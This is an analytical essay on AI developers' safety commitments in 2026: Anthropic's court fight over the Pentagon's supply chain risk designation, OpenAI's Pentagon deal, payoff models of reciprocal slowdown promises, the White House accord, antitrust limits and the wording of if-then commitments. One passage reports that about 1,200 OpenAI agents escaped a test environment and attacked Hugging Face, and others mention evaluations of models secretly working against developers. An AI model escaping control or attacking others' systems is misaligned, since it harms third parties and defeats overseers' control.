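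One such refusal happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin gave it little weight because Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticised the majority for citing refusals that the company later resolved, and asked whether a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a risk.

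The courts' legal conclusions are compatible. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not dispute that the California law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. It held that the 2018 act has no such requirement. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the act did require malicious intent.

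The majority and Lin give incompatible accounts of why the Pentagon acted, which matters for any developer deciding whether to announce a red line. If the majority is right, Anthropic would have received the same designation had it refused quietly. If Lin is right, going public greatly harmed the company, and a developer that insisted on the same terms privately might have lost only a contract.

Lin relied on timing and the government's own words. Nobody in the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the government punished the company the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's assessment listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Trump and Hegseth announced the measures on social media before the formal process began.

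But Hegseth first made the threat on 24 February, two days before that statement, and he tied it to the contract term. The government also pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished for it. The refusal therefore looks like the trigger, although Lin read a later government filing as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. Anthropic's publicity better explains the scale and tone of what followed, since a dispute over one clause hardly required a government-wide ban.

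On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) suggested in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation remained in force, so contractors could face orders to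 stop using Claude in their Pentagon work.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It stated three red lines: its models were not to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions about people. The first two are almost the same as Anthropic's, but OpenAI also accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused, which allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes.

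OpenAI reconciled the two by tying its limits to existing rules. The contract language it published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so it could weaken this limit without breaching the contract. OpenAI said it would also protect its red lines by running the models on its own cloud systems, keeping control of its safety software and involving staff with security clearances. Amodei told his employees that this "safety layer" was "safety theater".

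Many users were angry, and some deleted ChatGPT. Claude rose to the top of Apple's app rankings, and the head of OpenAI's robotics work resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to the deal against the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic.

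Pressure from its audience seems to have got OpenAI better terms after it signed. In the bargaining models in earlier sections, a negotiator uses an expected penalty to hold out before agreeing. OpenAI instead incurred the penalty first, which gave it a visible reason to ask for more. The Pentagon also had a reason to say yes, because it had just broken with one leading developer and could not easily risk a revolt at another.

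The new wording dealt with much the same subject as the phrase about bulk data that had reportedly divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the Pentagon could accept it from OpenAI in early March, it probably did not object to the subject itself. It may have objected to the exact words of the earlier phrase, since a ban on *intentional* surveillance permits more than a ban on analysing bulk data. It may also have been more willing to concede the point to a company that had already accepted its main demand.

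OpenAI's technical controls are hard to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic. A supplier that runs its model on its own cloud can interrupt it far more easily than one that has handed over a finished copy. The Pentagon evidently tolerated that power in OpenAI, which had accepted its principle. This suggests that its quarrel with Anthropic was less about technical risk than about who had the final say.

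### Was Anthropic tied by its public position?

Anthropic had a lot to lose by giving in. Amodei had published his essay on red lines weeks earlier, many of the company's staff had joined because of its reputation for safety, and Google's employees had shown that such staff could object to military work. On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic also replaced its promise to pause training. Abandoning its military limits in the same week would have left it with little credibility on safety.

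If fear of an audience had been the main reason, Anthropic would probably have been more accommodating in private than in public. The emails show no such difference on the two exclusions. This evidence is useful but imperfect, because a negotiator who is willing to yield won't usually tell the other side. Amodei told his employees that Anthropic had held its red lines "with integrity", but this is not much better evidence of his thinking. Employees were one of the audiences he had to satisfy, and a chief executive would say this whether or not fear of an audience was the main reason.

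The order of events counts more heavily against this explanation. Michael himself says Anthropic was already defending its red lines on 4 December, before the January essay and the newspaper reports. Its terms for military use had included these limits from the beginning. The company already faced some expectations because Amodei had written publicly about AI safety, but it made its prominent public commitment after the refusal.

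The two sides were still trading drafts six days after his statement of 26 February, so it did not end the bargaining either. In it he ruled out unrestricted use, but the two sides could still discuss what counts as surveillance or how much human control a weapon needs.

### Would Anthropic have refused anyway?

This is the best-supported explanation of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, gave specific reasons for both, and offered to leave if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. A company that wanted the contract but feared its staff's reaction would more likely have looked for wording that let it sign and still claim victory, as OpenAI did.

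Anthropic also kept refusing when doing so became very expensive. The company estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and eliminate between half and all of its defence-related sales. More than a hundred business customers asked what the designation meant for them. A penalty for giving in could explain the refusal on its own only if it were even larger than these losses. However, Anthropic did not know on 26 February how far the government would go, and it may have expected the courts to block the harshest measures.

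Anthropic's convictions are hard to separate from its concern for its public reputation. The company told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. Its managers may sincerely believe that, but employees and customers who believe it too would also punish them for acting otherwise. The two motives may be easier to distinguish if later models prove dependable enough for autonomous weapons, because Amodei objected to what today's technology can do. If Anthropic still refused after its own tests had resolved that objection, its public position would become a more likely reason.

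If Anthropic would have refused in private too, the breakdown was an impasse only if other terms could have suited both sides. Michael evidently thought they had almost found such terms. Lin did not describe the clauses in his last draft, so outsiders can't tell which side had moved, or whether "very close" was accurate or only meant to encourage a quick agreement.

### Was the government tied by its own ultimatum?

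Hegseth had committed himself before the deadline. On 9 January he ordered the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own. Lin thought the later punishment was meant as a public example, probably for other AI companies and defence contractors. With them watching, Hegseth had reason to fear that a compromise would weaken him in the next negotiation.

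By the evening of 27 February, Hegseth and President Trump had both publicly refused to do business on Anthropic's terms. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon's position "has never wavered and will never waver". If he had signed a compromise after Trump's post, he would also have been contradicting a president who could dismiss him. The government's lawyers later told the court that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action".

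Michael's conduct fits this explanation well. On 2 March he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, and on 4 March he was trying to finish a contract with it. The Pentagon's negotiator apparently still thought a deal was possible after its leaders had publicly ruled one out. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials urged the court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision came first and the reasons afterwards. They meant this as evidence that the reasons were a pretext, but the same sequence would be expected if officials had to carry out an announcement their superiors had already made.

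The March email could also mean that the designation was a bargaining tactic, and that Michael hoped Anthropic would sign to escape it. Lin thought the government would probably have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company. On either reading, the leaders had more room to negotiate than their statements suggested.

Events in April also suggest that the government could retreat when it wanted to. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually skilled at cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model, although Trump had written that the government would not do business with Anthropic again. There was no obvious political penalty. But Lin's order had by then suspended Trump's ban, so the agencies could say that they were free to use the company's products.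 The government and Anthropic could also work together on defensive cybersecurity without settling their dispute over surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon did not retreat in that dispute, and in November the government was still defending the designation in court.

Anthropic probably refused to sign in February out of conviction, and the government's public stance helps explain why a disagreement over two clauses was so hard to settle afterwards. Both sides had announced limits that conflicted, and in the bargaining models, talks are most likely to fail when this happens. This case differs from those models in an important way, because the government could also punish Anthropic for holding firm. A developer negotiating with a government therefore has to consider how the government might respond if it keeps to a published red line, in addition to the usual concern about how its audience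 will react if it doesn't.

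## Safety agreements between rival developers

Rival developers can rarely punish one another as the Pentagon punished Anthropic, but they can profit from one another's caution. If one company delays a model to test it further, its customers may buy from a competitor that didn't wait. A developer that wants the whole industry to slow down can therefore promise to slow down regardless of what its rivals do, or it can offer a reciprocal commitment to slow down only if they do too.

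### Why a lone promise attracts no followers

Suppose developers A and B are each considering two extra weeks of testing before their next release. If both do the extra testing, each gains $3 million, because neither loses customers to the other and both expect fewer expensive failures. If only one does, it loses $4 million and the other gains $5 million from customers who won't wait. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

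| | B adds two weeks | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A adds two weeks** | A +3, B +3 | A −4, B +5 |
| **A doesn't** | A +5, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

A is better off without the extra weeks whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore end up with nothing when they could have had $3 million each, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose A publicly promises to add the two weeks whatever B does, and would lose $12 million by breaking its word. B believes the promise and would gain $3 million by joining A or $5 million by carrying on as before, so it carries on, and A loses $4 million. A large audience cost helps a developer against an impatient customer, but here it only assures B that A will add the two weeks even if B does not.

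If A instead promises to add the weeks only if B does, B gets $3 million by joining and nothing by refusing, so it joins. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use the same reasoning in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* to argue that a commitment can solve the prisoner's dilemma only if it is conditional. Even an if-then commitment is unconditional in this sense, because it applies whatever rivals do.

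A reciprocal commitment still needs an audience that would penalize a breach. Once B has added its two weeks, A could gain another $2 million by breaking its word, so a breach has to cost A more than that, and B has to believe that it would. If B puts the chance of A keeping its word at p, joining is worth 3p − 4(1 − p) to B, which is positive only if p is above about 57%. A developer that has recently withdrawn a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, may struggle to persuade a rival that the chance is even that high.

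Dafoe and colleagues think companies and governments find conditional commitments much harder to construct on their own, probably because they have to bind themselves to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. If company A's commitment depends on what company B does, A's audience has to watch both companies. If A cuts its testing short and blames B for cheating, A's engineers can't tell whether to be angry until they know what B did.

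The condition can also be too demanding. If A will slow down only after B has, and B only after A has, both can keep their promises forever without either slowing down. Dafoe and colleagues describe a way around this, which the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact uses. Each state that joins promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise. All the obligations begin together, so no state has to go first.

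Developers could make a safety promise that takes effect only when enough of them have signed, but they would have to decide how many signatures are enough. If there are six developers and all must sign, one refusal releases the other five. If four signatures are enough, the willing companies can start without the other two, but will lose customers to them. A company that wants credit for supporting a slowdown but doesn't want to slow down can insist on a condition it knows won't be met.

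### A race in which developers may refuse to promise

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) mathematically model what happens when developers can choose whether to make a safety commitment. Two developers race for a large prize, working either safely or unsafely in each round. Safe work is slower and costs more, while unsafe work may cause a disaster that destroys the developer's winnings.

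In the main example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 100 for each round of safe work needed to win it. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, getting 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers also split it but finish sooner, so each gets 75 per round, or 37.5 if the chance of disaster is 50%. If only one developer is unsafe, it takes the whole prize, worth 75 per round after allowing for the same risk, and the safe one gets nothing. These figures leave out small sums from sales along the way and the cost of safety work. At that level of risk, the developers are in the same position as A and B.

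The dilemma exists only when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, the two developers would do better if both worked safely, but competition pushes them towards unsafe work. Below that range, they do better together by working unsafely. Above it, disaster is so likely that they work safely even without an agreement.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise to work safely. A promise takes effect only if both developers make it. Each developer can follow any of five strategies.

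| Strategy | Does it promise? | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Open refuser | No | Unsafely |
| Promise-breaker | Yes | Unsafely |
| Unpledged but safe | No | Safely |
| Promise-keeper | Yes | Safely if the rival has promised too, otherwise unsafely |
| Enforcer | Yes | Like the promise-keeper, but also punishes a rival that breaks its word |

Punishment slows a developer that breaks its safety promise, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main example. A developer that imposes the punishment also loses some of its own speed. In another version of the model, an outside institution such as the European Union does the punishing, so no developer acts as an enforcer. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refuses to make the promise.

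The enforcer does well because its promise is reciprocal. If the chance of disaster is 50%, two enforcers get 50 each. When an enforcer meets an open refuser, no agreement takes effect, so both work unsafely and get 37.5 each. A developer that worked safely whatever its rival did would get nothing against the refuser, which would get 75.

Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread among 100 developers that mostly copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else. Open refusers dominate when the risk is low, enforcers at the lower end of the middle range, and developers that work safely without any promise as the risk rises further.

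When punishment is effective and places little burden on the punisher, a rule that punishes all unsafe work also stops the low-risk gambles that leave both developers better off. When the burden is heavy, much of the unsafe work in the middle range continues. Voluntary promises did better in both cases, although some promise-breakers survived when the burden was heavy. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, but weaker when it could slow a promise-breaker by only half as much.

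These results depend on several assumptions that don't fit AI companies well. Developers in the model can see when a rival breaks its promise and can then cut its speed by two thirds, but no real developer can slow a competitor that much. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the promise-breaker's reputation instead, but real companies' record of broken promises gives little reason to think this would work. They also modeled a race between only two companies, though they expect broadly the same results with more. Imitation also takes many races to work, and only a handful of companies are building the most capable models.

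The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. When the risk is 30%, unsafe work is best for the two developers, but the calculation leaves out everyone else who might suffer from the disaster. Including them would shrink the range in which open refusal looks harmless, perhaps to nothing. The model gives a good reason to prefer reciprocal promises to one-sided ones, but a much weaker reason to leave alone developers that refuse to make them.

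### From a staff letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

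The same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive cited this attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI as his two reasons for slowing down, and proposed three steps (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
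2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. He made no such commitment to the second, which he said would require coordination across the industry and, for some measures, government support. This division fits the payoff table. A company risks little by hosting evaluators first, because doing so doesn't delay a model much, but slowing down alone could be very expensive. Amodei also called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and developers would need that kind of evidence before they could rely on reciprocal commitments.

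Three rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised evaluators employee-level access at his company. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Only Altman made a specific promise, and it concerned the least demanding step.

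Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't think an industry-wide slowdown was needed. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product and a company that sells one will fall behind. If he is right, the payoff table is wrong, because skipping the two weeks would lose a developer money and each company would add them without any agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that OpenAI did pause some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for its rivals. But the attack also shows a weakness in Zuckerberg's argument, because the agents attacked another company's systems during a test, and customers who cared only about the product they were buying would have had little reason to leave.

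In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei explains why he thinks one developer's promise can lead others to follow, in what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

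Suppose recruits and customers reward any developer that adds the two weeks, and the reward is worth $3 million. If A has promised to add them, B now gets $6 million by joining and $5 million by staying out, so it joins. If A hasn't, B would lose $1 million by adding them alone, so it doesn't. One developer still has to go first, but an unconditional promise is now enough to bring the other in. Altman's quick reply about evaluators is consistent with this account, though the only evidence for the general pattern is Amodei's experience of recruiting. A slowdown would need a much larger reward, since it costs the companies much more.

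On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

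All six companies signed together, so none had to go first. Meta signed despite Zuckerberg's doubts about a slowdown. He had little reason to refuse, because monitoring and audits don't require anyone to slow down.

### What the companies had done by December

| Promise or proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Work has begun; the first evaluator is Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture |
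| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Short pilot projects agreed with four organisations on 16 November |
| An internal monitoring team and an outside auditor at each company that signed the accord | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards and a review by a board committee | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| A common limit on the pace of development | No public evidence of an agreement |

The White House task force responsible for the accord adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It met the companies on 3 December, nine weeks after they signed, and they agreed on the dates in the table, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The wording remained cautious. For example, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January. The accord is still nonbinding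 (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

OpenAI's arrangements with its evaluators are the best test so far of a promise made to match a rival developer's. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which Zvi Mowshowitz considered good picks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

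Mowshowitz concluded that the work was useful but that the evaluators had nothing like an employee's access. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk to only some of its staff. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's first step.

Anthropic's arrangements have a different weakness. It pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Amodei reported in November that the work had started, but a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic might reasonably want confirmation from someone with less at stake.

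Even evaluators with full access couldn't settle every dispute between rivals. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results often provide little information about how a model will behave in other settings. A promise to wait until a model is "safe" would therefore be hard to verify. Evaluators could more easily confirm that a company had waited eight weeks, or had not started a training run above a certain size.

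### Did speaking in public help?

Public statements produced a promise from Altman within hours, but he could make it without anyone's consent. OpenAI took another nine weeks to agree terms with the evaluators. Nobody can say how long that agreement would have taken if Amodei and Altman had negotiated privately. Both companies were also under pressure from the summer's incidents and might have invited evaluators in anyway.

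Altman's promise gave people inside and outside OpenAI a standard to hold the company to. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher there, saw evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He pointed out that Altman had already promised evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other researchers in October. Two of the three believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

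Altman's promise of 12 September evidently gave the evaluators only limited bargaining leverage. They are small organisations that can do this work only if a developer gives them access, so they can't easily walk away from negotiations. OpenAI could also cite a second public commitment, the White House accord. It presented the November agreements as fulfilling that accord and, according to Mowshowitz, didn't mention Altman's promise. A looser joint commitment can thus give a company a respectable way to avoid a stricter one it made alone.

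Amodei had also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals.

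By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The public promises may have strengthened the evaluators' bargaining position, although questions from Reuters may have helped them as much.

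In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a smaller reciprocal deal. Each tested the other's public models for problems such as helping with misuse, and they published the results together on 27 August (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). Each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could run its tests. Neither had to delay a model, and each could see whether the other was doing its part. The exchange also survived a dispute over terms of use, in which Anthropic later cut off OpenAI's access. Both companies called the dispute unrelated (Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*). One successful exchange can't show that quiet talks work better than public ones, particularly since this one was much easier to arrange than a slowdown.

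Developers' published risk thresholds might be another obstacle. If a company accepts a common threshold looser than its own, its staff may accuse it of lowering its standards, and if it accepts a stricter one, people may ask why it was content with the old one. A joint minimum would avoid the first problem, but companies that measure different things would still find it difficult to work out which rules are stricter.

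There is no public evidence that differing thresholds have held up an agreement. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still testing models under their own frameworks in mid-November. They therefore lacked a common standard, but that doesn't mean differing thresholds were the reason. The companies may never have got as far as arguing about thresholds. The accord doesn't force them to yet, because the standards due in January are internal.

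### Competition law as another explanation

American developers may have made so little progress on a joint slowdown because such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that restrain trade. Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a deal on the pace of development as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. In December 2024, the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

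Before Amodei's essay, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already argued that fear of an investigation might deter developers even from clearly beneficial cooperation. Amodei asked for a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

The public replies to the essay then became evidence in a lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through their statements of 12 September, and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for. The Korea Times reported that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself.

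John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the developers had put themselves in a difficult position by the way they phrased things. Competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. The companies could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a side effect. "We must slow down" is probably a better message for worried employees and voters than "we must harmonise our procedures", but it gave others a reason to sue.

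Other lawyers think the risk is smaller. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's competition division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects them. Officials also distinguish between safety and pace. The 2014 government statement they cite as a model covers the exchange of technical information about cyber threats, but not necessarily the timing of releases or limits on what models can do (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*).

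The record up to December fits the legal explanation. Developers have tested each other's models and hired evaluators, which the law probably allows, but have not agreed on a pace of development, which it may prohibit. The record fits the payoff table equally well, because tests and evaluators are also much cheaper than a slowdown. Even with an exemption from Congress, each developer would still be tempted to keep going while the others slowed down. But an exemption would let them sign an enforceable contract, which would bind them more reliably than their audiences do.

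The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors. His suspicion is reasonable because an agreement between rivals can also lower safety standards. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

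The law therefore discourages developers from promising to slow down if their rivals do. An American developer can safely announce that it will slow down alone, but that is less useful because it gives rivals no reason to follow. If rivals accept a conditional promise, the result is much closer to the agreement that the subscribers are suing over. A statute that imposed the same limits on everyone would remove this difficulty, and in November Amodei proposed one that would include speed limits on AI development.

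Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Stanley Woodward, who runs its competition division, said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting". There is no public evidence that any of them has submitted a plan for a joint slowdown, so it is hard to tell whether the law is preventing one or developers would rather not have to decide on one.

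## Wording, monitoring and legal force

Until rival developers agree on a common rule, outsiders can hold each developer only to its own published commitments. Whether a developer has broken a commitment depends on what triggers it, what the developer must do and by when, and who decides whether the developer has complied.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into numbered safety levels (ASLs) and wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This meant defining the next level up by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3 protections, so the trigger was also the deadline. The sentence does not specify who would judge the definition, so Anthropic could decide for itself whether it was good enough.

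In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's policy at the time didn't publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the commitment in the 2023 policy had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy didn't include.

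Anthropic had delivered only part of what it promised in the 2023 text, but the 2025 text required nothing more of it. The company disclosed the change, but not in its main list of versions, so readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find it.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who later defended Anthropic's change of policy, helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he wrote that a developer should delay release or further development if a model reaches the stated capability before the safeguards are ready.

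His main example starts with a "tripwire", a model that could guide an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In the notes, he suggests this might mean a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

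Karnofsky thought this form could appeal both to people who expect dangerous models soon and to people who don't expect them at all. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million. A regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will cross the tripwire, and the developer thinks the chance is 5%. The developer expects the promise to cost it $1 million on average, and the regulator expects to get the safeguards, so both are happy to sign. If the model does cross the tripwire, however, the developer faces the full $20 million cost and has a strong reason to look for a way out.

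The capability is also hard to measure. Researchers cannot test it directly, because that would involve making weapons. They can give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these tests is probably far from the tripwire, but a good result does little to establish whether a model has reached it. Anthropic cited this difficulty when it dropped its promise to pause.

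Karnofsky proposes a buffer, which would make the safeguards compulsory once tests suggest that a model is close to the dangerous ability. A buffer makes a breach easier to establish, because outsiders need only compare the test score with the published limit. However, the developer will sometimes have to adopt safeguards that its model doesn't need.

The promised action can be worded as loosely as the trigger. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as Karnofsky quoted it in 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would put development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Google could have kept this commitment by improving its tests and continuing to train, so a rival that slowed down because it expected Google to pause would have misread it.

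### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed joint promises at a summit in Seoul. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its strongest sentence commits the companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below certain thresholds.

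Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the document. Outsiders should be able to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold, but nobody is assigned to do this. Companies must report publicly on what they are doing, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking them.

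A company could apparently have met that last requirement by writing "no outsiders take part". The easiest promise to check was the one with a deadline, which required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in 2025.

The signatories also reserved the right to let their methods "evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. The joint text seems to have stayed the same. The UK government's page (2024) lists one later update, in February 2025, which added more signatories.

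The commitments' loose wording probably helped get American, Chinese, Korean and Emirati companies to sign the same document. It also makes it harder for anyone to hold them to specific measures. A government that wants a signatory to run a particular test can ask why the company's framework doesn't include it, but can't cite a sentence that requires it.

### Room to revise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what safeguards they require. OpenAI announced that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.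 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

Karnofsky's primer had recommended an "escape clause" of this kind. Without one, careful developers might keep their promises while a careless one built the most capable models. The clause makes an if-then commitment partly reciprocal, because the developer's obligation then depends in part on what rivals do.

OpenAI's wording lets the company judge whether each condition is met, including whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. A bidder in a British takeover can't reserve a right to raise a "final" offer on terms this subjective. The last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, also lets it weaken them a lot. If a developer tests for eight weeks and a careless rival for two, the developer could cut its testing to three weeks and still be more protective than the rival.

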